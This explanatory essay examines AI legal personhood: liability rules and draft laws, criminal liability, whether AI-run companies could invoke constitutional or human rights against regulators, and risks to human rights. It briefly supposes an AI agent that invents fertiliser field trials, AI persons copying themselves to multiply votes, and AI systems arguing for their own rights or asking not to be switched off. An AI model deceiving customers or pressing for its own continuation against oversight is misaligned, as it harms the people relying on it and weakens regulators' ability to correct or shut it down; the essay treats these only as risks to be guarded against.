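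In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission signalled that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records the withdrawal in October 2025. Claims against businesses that use AI but don't make it therefore depend on the negligence law of 27 countries, and a member state that created AI persons could weaken those claims more freely than it could weaken product liability.

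### Laws against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", the defence that Rivers found remarkable. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some developers had tried this defence. The provision began as Assembly Bill 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Ohio's stalled bill would go further by naming the owner or user as responsible, and Kentucky's proposal applies a similar idea to crime.

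AB 316 does not make anyone liable. Lido could still argue that the gas leak was unforeseeable or that something else caused the injury, and it could offer evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". This last exception would become much more important if California recognised AI persons. At present, a jury cannot assign the agent a share of the blame because it is neither a person nor an entity. An AI-run company would be both, so Lido could argue that the AI company was 60 percent at fault, which is close to the argument that AB 316 forbids.

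That would cost the guest money, because since 1986 defendants in California have generally owed only their own share of damages for pain and suffering, and any share that falls on a company without assets goes unpaid. If California recognized AI systems as legal persons, its legislators would need to amend this exception at the same time.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has enacted no general rule on AI developers' liability, but its members have drafted several. The most recent is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published as an outline on 19 November 2026 and as a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The pool accident looks like such an action, so the guest might not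 need to find out which human made a mistake. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so stricter state rules could stay in force.

Representative Lori Trahan released a narrower draft, the CLAIM Act, on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Kaitlyn Stone of the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Senate negotiators were working on another duty of care in September, but Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block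 unsafe models* that their draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override could remove rules such as AB 316.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. An AI-run company that owned its agent would therefore count as a developer, alongside the firm that built the model. The drafters probably didn't have such a company in mind, but under their definition an AI person could easily become an additional defendant.

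None of these proposals is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and legislators will have to reintroduce anything that has not passed by then.

### Replacing, joining or channelling

A legislature that created AI persons could let them replace or join the existing defendants, or it could put all liability on one party. Suppose Lido has moved the agent into an AI person with $300,000 in assets and no insurance. Lido was careless in turning off the approval setting, and the developer sold a defective model. Lido and the developer can both pay, and a court considers them equally responsible.

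If the AI person replaced them, the guest would get $300,000 and nobody would owe her the other $1.7 million. If it joined them under joint and several liability, she would collect the full $2 million.

The third method, channelling, comes from nuclear law. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions of the early 1960s, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue the firms that designed or supplied the plant. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security, and countries may cap what it owes. This way, victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. The EU's new directive leaves nuclear accidents to these treaties where they apply.

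| Arrangement | AI person pays | Lido pays | Developer pays | Guest receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI person | – | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| AI person replaces the others | $300,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $300,000 |
| AI person joins, and each defendant owes the full amount | $300,000 | $850,000 | $850,000 | $2 million |
| AI person joins, but each defendant owes only its share (60, 20 and 20 percent) | $300,000 of the $1.2 million it owes | $400,000 | $400,000 | $1.1 million |
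| All liability goes to the developer | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million | $2 million |
| All liability goes to the AI person, with compulsory insurance of $2 million | $2 million, through its insurer | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million |

The victim's recovery differs by $900,000 between the two versions of joining, although the AI person has the same assets in both. Adding a defendant can therefore leave a victim worse off if the court then divides the blame. Channelling all liability to the AI person is no better than replacement unless insurance or capital is available to cover it.

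Two model bills for American states from the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood, resemble the better versions. One (2026) comes close to channelling. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". According to the institute's summary, deployers and users would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. Unlike in nuclear law, victims could still bring negligence claims. The other bill resembles joining. It would classify these models as products and allow joint and several liability among everyone in the chain that supplied one.

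Channelling suits nuclear power because each plant has one licensed operator, on one site, under constant inspection. An AI developer may have thousands of business customers and know little about how most of them use the model. If the developer had to pay for every accident, Lido would have less reason to keep the approval setting on. The developer could write safety conditions into its contracts, but then a private company would be deciding how careful its customers must be. Joining is the better rule for ordinary accidents like this one. Channelling to the developer makes more sense for catastrophes, because few of its customers could pay for them.

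### The price of keeping everyone liable

Joining protects victims only if personhood reduces other parties' liability by no more than the AI person has actually paid the victim. The statute would have to bar courts from reducing what Lido and the developer owe the guest by the AI person's share of fault, and bar Lido from treating its own agent as an independent contractor.

This rule would help regulators as well as victims. A state may have only a handful of inspectors for thousands of AI persons. If Lido risks losing $850,000, its lawyers have a reason to ask for logs, tests and approval steps before any inspector visits. Lido also couldn't escape the guest's claim by letting the AI person fail and starting another. In its comments on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption,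 would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It also warns that the blueprint gives only a principle, which somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

Regulators can also offer relief from liability to those who meet certain conditions. A 2025 Senate bill called the RISE Act would have protected developers from certain lawsuits if they published details of how their models worked and failed. According to VentureBeat, developers would have lost this protection if they acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to update the documents after finding a new flaw. A state could make a similar offer to owners whose AI persons pass regular shutdown drills. If personhood already protected owners from such lawsuits, officials would have little left to offer.

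The drawback is that few businesses would want the status. Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter of Delaware's bill, gave limited liability as the reason for entering the sandbox. Under a strict version of the rule, Lido would answer for the agent's conduct as if it ran the agent itself, so it would have no protection from claims by injured strangers. It would still have protection from the AI person's lenders and suppliers, a separate set of accounts, and perhaps an exemption from some regulation. That might be enough for a firm that wants to raise money for a single project, but probably not for many others.

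Lido could also avoid the new status by putting the agent in an ordinary subsidiary. To prevent this, the rule, like the conditions in Delaware's draft, would have to cover every company that an AI agent runs, and business owners would oppose it much more strongly.

How much low demand for registration matters depends on why the legislature created AI persons. If it wanted to give victims an additional source of payment, low demand would do no harm, because victims would keep the claims they have now. But if it wanted to bring untraceable agents onto a public register, the state would have to make registration compulsory.

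### Could an AI person commit a crime?

American courts have convicted companies of crimes for over a century. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could be criminally liable for what its agents did in the course of their work. A convicted company can face a fine, a court-appointed monitor, exclusion from government contracts or the loss of a licence. An AI person could face all of these penalties too.

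Proving guilt would be harder, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which prosecutors usually prove through an employee. If only software was involved, there may be no such employee. Banteka cites Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor who would treat a company's AI as part of the company's mind. Delaware's draft includes a presumption that an agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, but prosecutors probably could not rely on it, because the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell a jury to apply a similar presumption.

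If an AI person has few assets, fines would deter its owner no better than damages do, and they may use up money its victims could have collected. If the AI that the guest sued paid a $200,000 fine first, only $100,000 would remain for her. An AI person should therefore compensate its victims before it pays fines.

It is uncertain whether punishment would deter the software. An agent might take a penalty into account, but only if its training gave it goals that the penalty threatens. Suspending or retraining the agent could prevent a repeat, and a regulator can order either without a criminal trial. A conviction would add public condemnation, which some victims may want. Christina Mulligan, whom Banteka also cites, argues in *Revenge Against Robots* that punishing a robot could satisfy the people it harmed.

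The larger danger is that prosecutors would accept a guilty plea from an AI person and drop the case against the people behind it. Companies already have an incentive to offer such bargains, and they would give up especially little by letting an AI person take the blame, since the AI has no career to lose and can't go to prison. A statute could require prosecutors to explain in writing why they had not charged a human being before they accept any such plea.

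## Could an AI person use constitutional or human rights against its regulators?

A company that the government prosecutes, fines or closes can challenge the action in court using rights that no legislature chose to give it. American companies rely on the Constitution, and European ones on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries. An ordinary statute cannot take these rights away. A legislature that creates AI persons only so that they can trade and pay damages might therefore unintentionally give them some immunity from its own regulators.

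No court has decided whether an AI person would have constitutional or human rights. The best guide is how companies obtained theirs, because some of the judges' reasons depend on there being people behind the company.

### How American companies gained constitutional rights

Companies first gained constitutional protection for their property. The Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, forbids states to deprive any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny any person equal protection. In an 1886 tax dispute between a California county and a railway, the chief justice told the lawyers that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether equal protection covered companies, since they all agreed that it did. The remark appears only in the court reporter's notes, but later justices treated companies as persons under the whole amendment.

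Companies later gained protection against searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector asked to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, and its president refused to let him in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but said a judge could issue it without any suspicion of a violation if the agency had picked the firm under a neutral inspection plan. Companies have even less protection when they are in closely regulated trades, such as selling firearms, or when an agency demands their records.

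The main case on speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts had made it a crime for a company to spend money on a ballot question that did not materially affect its business, and the law declared that questions solely about taxing individuals never had such an effect. Two banks and three companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. The state's highest court ruled against them, reasoning that a company's right to speak comes from its property and so covers only its business interests. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, saying that the state court had "posed the wrong question". It asked instead whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect, and held that debate about a referendum was plainly speech of that kind.

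In a footnote, the justices left aside elections for public office. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) later allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited amounts of their own money supporting or opposing candidates, as long as they act independently of the campaigns.

*The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) adds the free exercise of religion to the list, citing *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). That is slightly misleading, because the case rested on a statute, not the Constitution. Two families who owned businesses objected on religious grounds to paying for health insurance that covered certain contraceptives, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which protects a "person's" exercise of religion. Congress could exclude AI persons from that Act by a simple majority. Since 1997 the Act has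 restricted only the federal government, so an AI person could not use it against a state such as Delaware.

### People behind the company, or people listening to it?

Judges have justified these rights in two ways. The clearest statement of the first is in *Hobby Lobby*, where Justice Samuel Alito wrote that calling a company a person is a fiction meant to protect human beings. Guarding a company against searches protects its employees' privacy, and compensating it for seized property protects everyone with a stake in its finances. He added that companies "cannot do anything at all" apart from the people who own, run and work for them.

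An AI-run company can sign contracts, publish articles and move money without any of those people, even if it has no owner. If Alito's reason is right, a company with no human members, such as the one Bayern designed, should have no constitutional rights, because there is nobody behind it to protect. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives this view some support by pointing out that most juristic persons are groups of human beings, with exceptions such as rivers and Indian temples.

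Most AI persons would have an owner, however, and the company in Delaware's draft has only one, which makes its constitutional claims easier to argue. In *Hobby Lobby*, the justices stressed that each company belonged to a single family whose sincerity nobody disputed, and they doubted that the scattered shareholders of a large company like IBM would ever agree on a religion. A sole owner doesn't need anyone else's agreement. Regulators can hold a human owner responsible, but the company can also invoke that owner's rights.

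The owner's link to the company is weaker for speech than for property. Seizing a company's lorries makes its owner poorer, whoever manages it, but if officials block an article that the agent wrote and the owner never read, it is hard to say they have silenced the owner. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a social media case. She asked whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still carrying out a human's choice about what to express.

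The second justification is about the audience. *Bellotti* held that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source", and this reasoning applies equally to software. The Supreme Court had already protected an audience whose speaker probably had no rights of its own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law requiring the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The justices relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it, not those of the foreign governments that sent it.

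Lawyers for Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, have tried this argument. After a teenager who had used the service killed himself, his parents sued in 2024, and the company argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". According to the Institute for Family Studies, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, the part of the argument that would help an AI person most.

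The institute expects First Amendment case law to favour broad speech rights for AI systems, held through the companies that develop them. It also fears that developers could escape nearly all regulation by arguing that everything an AI system does is speech, since software acts only through information. This second fear goes too far, because the government already punishes fraud, threats and price-fixing, which also consist of words.

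An audience's rights are also limited, because they protect access to information, not the survival of a particular speaker. Readers who can get the same news elsewhere lose little when one publisher closes. The speaker's identity also still matters in elections, despite what *Bellotti* said about the source of speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling that upheld the ban on campaign spending by foreign nationals. The lower court had justified the ban because foreign nationals are not members of the American political community, and a legislature could say the same of an AI agent. Forrest, who is open to giving rights to sentient AI, also thinks its speech would need limits, because unlimited First Amendment rights could expose people to manipulation through mass misinformation.

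If judges followed only Alito's reasoning, companies would lose their rights as human beings withdrew from them. The audience argument is a bigger problem for regulators because it would keep some protection however few human beings were involved, but it covers only speech. To protect its bank account, a company with no human members would have to rely on the word "person" alone. *Hobby Lobby* offers it some help, because Alito also wrote that "no known understanding" of that word covers only some corporations. But he was interpreting a statute and had no reason to consider a company without people.

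### Europe protects companies by name

The European Convention leaves less room for argument about property. The first article of its first protocol, reproduced in UK Human Rights Blog's *Protocol 1 Article 1*, begins: "Every natural or legal person is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of his possessions." If a European country made an AI system a legal person, the ordinary meaning of these words would cover it. The same article lets a state take property in the public interest under conditions set by law, and control the use of property "in accordance with the general interest".

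Companies have won large cases at the European Court of Human Rights. In 2014 it ordered Russia to pay about €1.87 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the tax authorities had pursued into bankruptcy. Russia had argued that the case should end because Yukos no longer existed. The judges rejected this argument because it would let a state escape a complaint by dissolving the company that made it. Dissolving an AI person might therefore not end its case against the regulator that dissolved it.

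Permission to do business can also count as property. ECHR Caselaw's *Business license is property protected by the European Convention of Human Rights* describes a dispute in Moldova in which both sides accepted that a quarry company's licence was a possession and that withdrawing it interfered with the company's rights. A European regulator should expect the same argument from any AI person whose registration it cancels.

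Some national constitutions are more selective. Germany's extends basic rights to domestic legal persons only "to the extent that the nature of such rights permits", and its Constitutional Court has traditionally justified this extension by reference to the people behind the company. A German judge could therefore use that reasoning to deny basic rights to a company with no human members. The European Court of Human Rights has not needed such a test, because the companies that have brought cases there have always had people behind them.

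### The American Convention protects only human beings

Latin American countries made a different choice. The American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States signed but never ratified, defines a person as a human being. Panama asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether companies could still have rights under it. The judges unanimously said no in *Advisory Opinion OC-22/16* (2016), as a published introduction to the ruling with the same title (2018) explains. They considered the definition's wording, its purpose, its place in the wider system and how the law had evolved, according to Bohl's *A Commentary on Recent developments in the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2016).

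According to DPLF's *Do human rights belong to humans exclusively?* (2016), they also compared other human rights systems and found that most international and regional bodies do not give human rights to legal persons. The exceptions were Europe and the United Nations committee on racial discrimination. So a legal system can let companies own property, make contracts and sue without also giving them human rights.

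*Inter-American Court Advisory Opinion Analyzes Rights of Legal Entities* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2016) lists the opinion's exceptions as trade unions and indigenous and tribal communities. These are groups of people exercising rights together, and an AI person would not resemble them. Human beings can also complain when a state violates their own rights by acting against their company. In *Granier v. Venezuela* (2015), the government had refused to renew the licence of a television channel that criticised it, and the Inter-American Court found that this violated the freedom of expression of the channel's shareholders and journalists.

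This matters for Argentina, a party to the American Convention. President Milei wants to create what he calls "non-human corporations" (Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). Such a corporation could bring complaints to the Inter-American Court only through human shareholders. If it had none, Argentina's own constitution might still protect its property.

### One shutdown under three systems

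Suppose an AI agent runs Hayloft, a company that sells fertiliser to farms and publishes a daily newsletter on crop prices. One woman owns the company, which has $600,000 in the bank. A regulator discovers that the agent has invented field trials for a fertiliser. It orders Hayloft to stop trading, tells the hosting firm to suspend the agent and begins to dissolve the company. The month before, Hayloft's newsletter had accused the regulator of protecting a rival. Hayloft goes to court and argues that it had no hearing, that it has lost its property, and that the regulator is censoring it.

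In the United States, the complaint about the hearing is the most promising. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court ruled that they could suspend him without a prior hearing but had to give him one promptly afterwards. Regulators could therefore close Hayloft on Monday, but its owner should get a hearing soon afterwards.

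The Delaware General Assembly's bill would make the Sandbox Committee's suspension decisions final, with no appeal. But a state cannot stop a federal court from hearing a constitutional claim, so the owner could still sue the officials there. Delaware would then have to defend the lack of an appeal as well as the suspension.

Hayloft's property argument is weaker. Nobody has a right to sell fertiliser by citing invented trials, and the government does not owe compensation for stopping a fraud. The company would have a much better claim if the state kept whatever remained of the $600,000 after customers, creditors and fines were paid. If Hayloft only rents the model, an order to delete the weights would destroy the developer's property, and the developer could object in its own name.

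The censorship argument depends on the regulator's motive. *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because prostitution was taking place there, even though the closure also stopped it from selling books. Similarly, a regulator may close Hayloft for fraud even though its newsletter closes too. It may not do so if an official's emails show that the real reason was the article about the rival, because the government may not punish protected speech on a pretext. It would be safer for the regulator to stop Hayloft selling fertiliser but leave the newsletter running, which would also answer any complaint from the farmers who read the newsletter.

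European judges would look more closely at whether the shutdown was excessive. In *Tre Traktorer Aktiebolag v Sweden* (1989), officials withdrew a restaurant's alcohol licence with immediate effect because of financial irregularities, and the business collapsed. The judges held that the company's economic interests in running the restaurant were possessions, but that Sweden had struck a fair balance in withdrawing the licence. The company, which had a single shareholder, also complained that no court could examine the decision, according to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Tre Traktörer Aktiebolag v. Sweden*, and the judges upheld that complaint.

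Regulators can also lose at the balancing stage. In *Megadat.com v. Moldova* (2008), officials cancelled the licences of the country's largest internet provider because it reported a change of address late. The Strasbourg court found this far out of proportion. Inventing field trials is much more serious, so Hayloft would probably lose if the regulator had evidence of it, but an AI person closed for filing a form late might win.

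| Hayloft's complaint | United States | European Convention | American Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | Strong if no prompt hearing follows the shutdown | Strong if no court can review the order | Not open to the company; its owner may complain about her own rights |
| Loss of property | Weak against an order that stops fraud; strong if the state keeps the leftover money | Plausible, and depends on whether a milder order would have worked | The owner may complain if she has lost property of her own |
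| Censorship | Weak unless the regulator was punishing the newsletter | Similar, with a closer look at whether the order was excessive | The owner may complain if the order restricted her own expression |
| Any of these, if no human being owned Hayloft | Uncertain; the speech claim could still rest on readers' rights | The wording on property covers it, but no court has ruled | The company has no claim |

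Even where Hayloft's claims are strong, they mostly entitle it to a fair procedure, a regulator with honest motives or a proportionate order. None would give it a right to keep deceiving farmers. The greater danger is that a judge might suspend the shutdown while considering the arguments. Delaware's rule that only the owner may sue for the company would keep the agent from adding its own claims. But the draft also lets a dissolved company continue lawsuits while it settles its affairs, so the owner could keep litigating for the company after dissolution.

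### Can a statute keep these rights out?

A legislature could start with a closed list of capacities, allowing an AI person only to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. This works well for rights that come from the legislature's own statutes, but badly for constitutional rights, because it relies on an argument the Supreme Court rejected in *Bellotti*. Massachusetts had argued that companies have only the rights the state grants them, because the state creates them. In a footnote, the Court denied that states are "free to define the rights of their creatures without constitutional limit". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could deny companies every constitutional guarantee, including due process.

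A list may still help if it limits the company's purpose rather than its speech. Delaware's draft confines a company to its stated purpose, so one formed to rent out scaffolding could not finance a political campaign. Massachusetts had singled out speech on particular subjects, whereas a general limit on purpose would apply equally to campaigning and to unrelated business. Campaigners in Montana proposed a related ballot initiative in 2025, under which the state would stop granting companies the power to spend money on politics. Judges who followed *Bellotti* closely might see both proposals as the Massachusetts restriction in different words.

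A clause denying an AI person "all other rights" would meet the same objection. But it could affect whether the company's registration counts as property under American law. The Supreme Court looks to state law to decide whether someone is entitled to keep a benefit, so a registration that officials can cancel for any reason may not be property. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), however, the Court ruled that once a state entitles someone to keep a benefit, it cannot choose an unfair procedure for taking it away. Delaware's draft lists grounds for suspension, which suggests that the company would be entitled to keep its registration, although the broadest ground gives officials almost unlimited discretion.

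A clause giving officials unlimited discretion to cancel registrations would avoid hearings, but it would have a serious drawback, because an honest owner could lose a business just because an official disliked it. The clause would also leave the company's money, contracts and speech protected as before. The draft's reserved power would not solve the problem either, since it addresses only the objection that a charter is a contract.

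Consent looks more promising, because companies can waive their right to a hearing. The statute could require every owner to agree, before registering, that the regulator may suspend the company immediately. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), a company had agreed in a business contract that its creditor could obtain a judgment against it without notice. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement because the company had given up its rights knowingly and received something in return.

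Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may refuse to give someone a benefit, but it may not offer the benefit only to those who give up a constitutional right. In *Terral v. Burke Construction Co.* (1922), the Supreme Court stopped Arkansas from cancelling an out-of-state company's licence because the company had used the federal courts. *Citizens United* applied similar reasoning to limited liability and the other advantages of incorporation, holding that a state cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in exchange for them.

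The doctrine is notoriously inconsistent, but courts are usually more likely to uphold conditions that serve the purpose of the scheme than conditions that reach beyond it. An owner's agreement to keep logs, submit to inspections and accept an immediate suspension is obviously connected to the safety of AI-run companies, unlike a promise never to criticise the regulator or go to federal court. European judges are also suspicious of consent given under pressure. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a butcher accused of overcharging for pork had paid a settlement to keep officials from closing his shop before trial. The Strasbourg court held that he had not freely given up his right to a hearing.

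Instead of trying to abolish the right to a hearing, a legislature could provide one that does not delay the shutdown:

> The regulator may suspend an AI person immediately if it has reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm. The owner may ask a court to review the suspension, and the court must hear the case within seven days. The suspension stays in force until the court decides. Only a human being may bring the case.

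The first two sentences follow *Barry v. Barchi* and would answer the complaint that succeeded in the Swedish case. The third deals with delay, although it could not bind a federal judge hearing a constitutional claim. The last would stop an agent from flooding the court, but it might need an exception for owners that are companies, which could act through a named human representative. The clause would take up some of the state's judges' time, but the regulator could act on Monday morning and would usually have a good answer to Hayloft's strongest complaint.

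In the United States, only a constitutional amendment could settle the matter completely. It would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 states. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed an amendment that would reserve constitutional rights for natural persons. That is far too broad a response to AI, because it would also take those rights from newspapers, churches and charities, which are legal persons too. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), for example, a civil rights organisation relied on constitutional rights to keep its members' names from a hostile state government. A narrower amendment could deny constitutional rights only to entities that no human owns or controls, but the founders of such entities would then have a reason to appoint a human owner in name only.

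American judges could reach a similar result without an amendment. Under *Bellotti*, whether companies have a particular guarantee depends on its "nature, history, and purpose", and according to *Hobby Lobby*, the purpose of giving companies rights is to protect people. A court could combine these principles to deny an ownerless AI company every right except those that protect its audience. Formal change would be harder in Europe, because amending the Convention normally requires every member country to agree. A European government that wanted to keep AI systems outside the words "every natural or legal person" would do better not to make them legal persons, and to leave their property and contracts in the hands of an existing company.

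## Would AI personhood weaken the rights of human beings?

Opponents of AI personhood often say that it would dilute human rights, which can mean at least four things. AI persons might crowd human beings out of markets, public debate and the courts. A system that can copy itself might multiply any right the law gives to each person. Calling a machine a person might diminish human dignity. And companies might use AI persons to escape duties they owe to people. A law that prevented one of these harms might not prevent the others, and some of the fears are much better founded than others.

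### Crowding people out

Monasteries once posed a version of the first problem for English kings. When a landholder died, his lord could collect a payment from the heir. A monastery never died, so land that passed to one stopped producing these payments. Edward I banned such transfers in 1279, later kings sold exemptions, and some restrictions stayed in English law until 1960.

An AI-run company would not die and could work around the clock. Yuval Noah Harari, whom Brakel quotes, fears that companies without humans "could become the most successful corporations in the world", lobbying politicians and taking people to court. The Institute for Family Studies expects AI personhood to entrench developers' political power. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale compare robot rights with corporate rights, which they blame for weakening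 the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

Debt collection shows how companies can dominate a public service. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that debt claims in American state courts rose from fewer than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, roughly a quarter of all civil cases. Fewer than one in ten defendants had a lawyer, and courts decided more than 70 percent of the cases by default, typically because the defendant did not respond. Software that drafts a lawsuit for a few cents could push these numbers much higher.

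Supporters of AI personhood can reply that giving rights to AI systems need not reduce anyone else's. If an AI person buys a sandwich shop, everyone else may still own one, and customers may get lower prices. This is true of the right to own property, but land, judges' time and readers' attention are limited, so AI persons could leave less of them for humans. Each claim that an AI person holds also places a duty on somebody else. When New York let married women keep their own property in 1848, husbands lost control of it. Hardly anyone now regrets that loss, but it shows that new rights can take something away from existing holders, so there has to be a good reason for granting them.

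But much of the crowding would happen without personhood. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them. Brakel fears that AI systems with free-speech rights would flood public debate and sue to overturn rules on labelling AI-generated content. Such flooding is already possible, but personhood would also allow the lawsuits, unless the statute lets only a human being sue on the system's behalf.

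Crowding is therefore a serious risk, but personhood would usually be a minor cause of it, except where an AI person has no human owner. An ordinary company's profits eventually reach people, who spend them or leave them to their heirs, whereas an AI person without a human owner could reinvest its profits forever. This is a good reason to require a human owner, but a weak reason to deny AI persons the capacity to trade.

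### Multiplying a right by copying

The "rights monster" in the title of Hoel and Aguirre's paper recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that enjoys resources so much more than anyone else that a rule of maximising total happiness would give it everything. A rights monster would disempower people by accumulating rights, most simply by being copied. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that AI systems with the vote would soon outnumber human voters, because people cannot clone themselves. In 2018, Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, gave Gizmodo a similar warning about mass-produced robots.

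The effect depends on the right, as some invented figures show.

| What the law grants | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each in a town referendum | Residents reject a new warehouse by 6,000 votes to 4,000 | 2,001 copies vote for the warehouse, which wins by one vote |
| Up to 20 small claims each per year | Residents file 4,000 claims, and the court can hear 5,000 | 1,000 copies file 20,000 more; if the court picks cases at random, it hears about 830 of the residents' claims |
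| An equal share of a $600 million public fund | 600,000 residents receive $1,000 each | 400,000 copies join, and each share falls to $600 |
| Ownership of property | One AI person owns $1 million | 1,000 copies own the same $1 million between them |

Ordinary companies have already given one person many votes. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property there vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager voted 31 times on behalf of different LLCs. The city later changed its rules.

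Capping the number of copies would not be enough. In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons that can divide and merge at will. One could split into 2,001 voters the day before a referendum and merge back into one the day after. It would be safer to reserve for human beings every right that the law counts per head, such as the vote.

Beyond copying, Hoel and Aguirre describe a slippery slope in which AI systems would use almost any right to obtain more. Hoel adds that people anthropomorphise AI more readily than they do companies, and that AI systems can argue for their own rights. He also writes that an AI running a company "inherits" the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. That is not quite accurate for a company with a human owner, because the company holds the rights and the owner can replace the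 AI. If nobody owns the company, the distinction makes little practical difference.

The history of American companies partly supports the slippery slope argument. Companies won constitutional protection for their property and speech through more than a century of lawsuits, as Hoel and Aguirre would predict. But despite their money and lawyers, they still cannot vote for governor or president. AI persons might be more persuasive than companies, but nobody has evidence yet of how judges or legislators would respond to them.

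The ability to copy AI systems is a decisive objection to giving AI persons votes or equal shares of public money. It is a weak objection to letting them own property and make contracts, because copying an AI system does not increase its wealth or its number of customers. The objection is stronger for limited liability, because an owner can gain more protection by splitting one business into many.

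### Cheapening the word "person"

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the European Commission not to create the "electronic persons" that Parliament had suggested. By April it had 156 signatories, including the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila. The number had risen to 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author also signed. Euronews (2018) reported that the signatories called the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

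The signatories, whom Gizmodo quotes, argued that neither existing model of personhood fits a robot. If the law treated a robot like a natural person, the robot would have rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, "thus directly confronting the Human rights". If the law treated it like a company, human beings would have to represent and direct it, and the signatories said that a robot has no such people behind it.

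The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the first half of the signatories' argument was circular, because it said that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. If they meant that a robot's rights might conflict with a human being's, he said, that is true of all rights. The first half also objected to something Parliament had not suggested, since its proposal was a way of paying for damage, not a grant of human rights. The second half was stronger, because a robot with no human in control of it would be hard to hold to account, but that is a reason to require a human controller and has little to do with dignity.

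Defenders of AI personhood can also point out that companies and rivers are already legal persons, and human rights have not ended. People still fish in the Whanganui River, for example. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, share Kurki's view that personhood is a bundle that societies can split up to suit the problem at hand. On this view, registering an AI-run company implies nothing about the worth of a human being. The comparison has limits, because Birhane and colleagues claim that corporate personhood undermined workers' rights, not that it ended them. AI systems can also flirt with people and ask not to be switched off, which rivers and companies cannot do.

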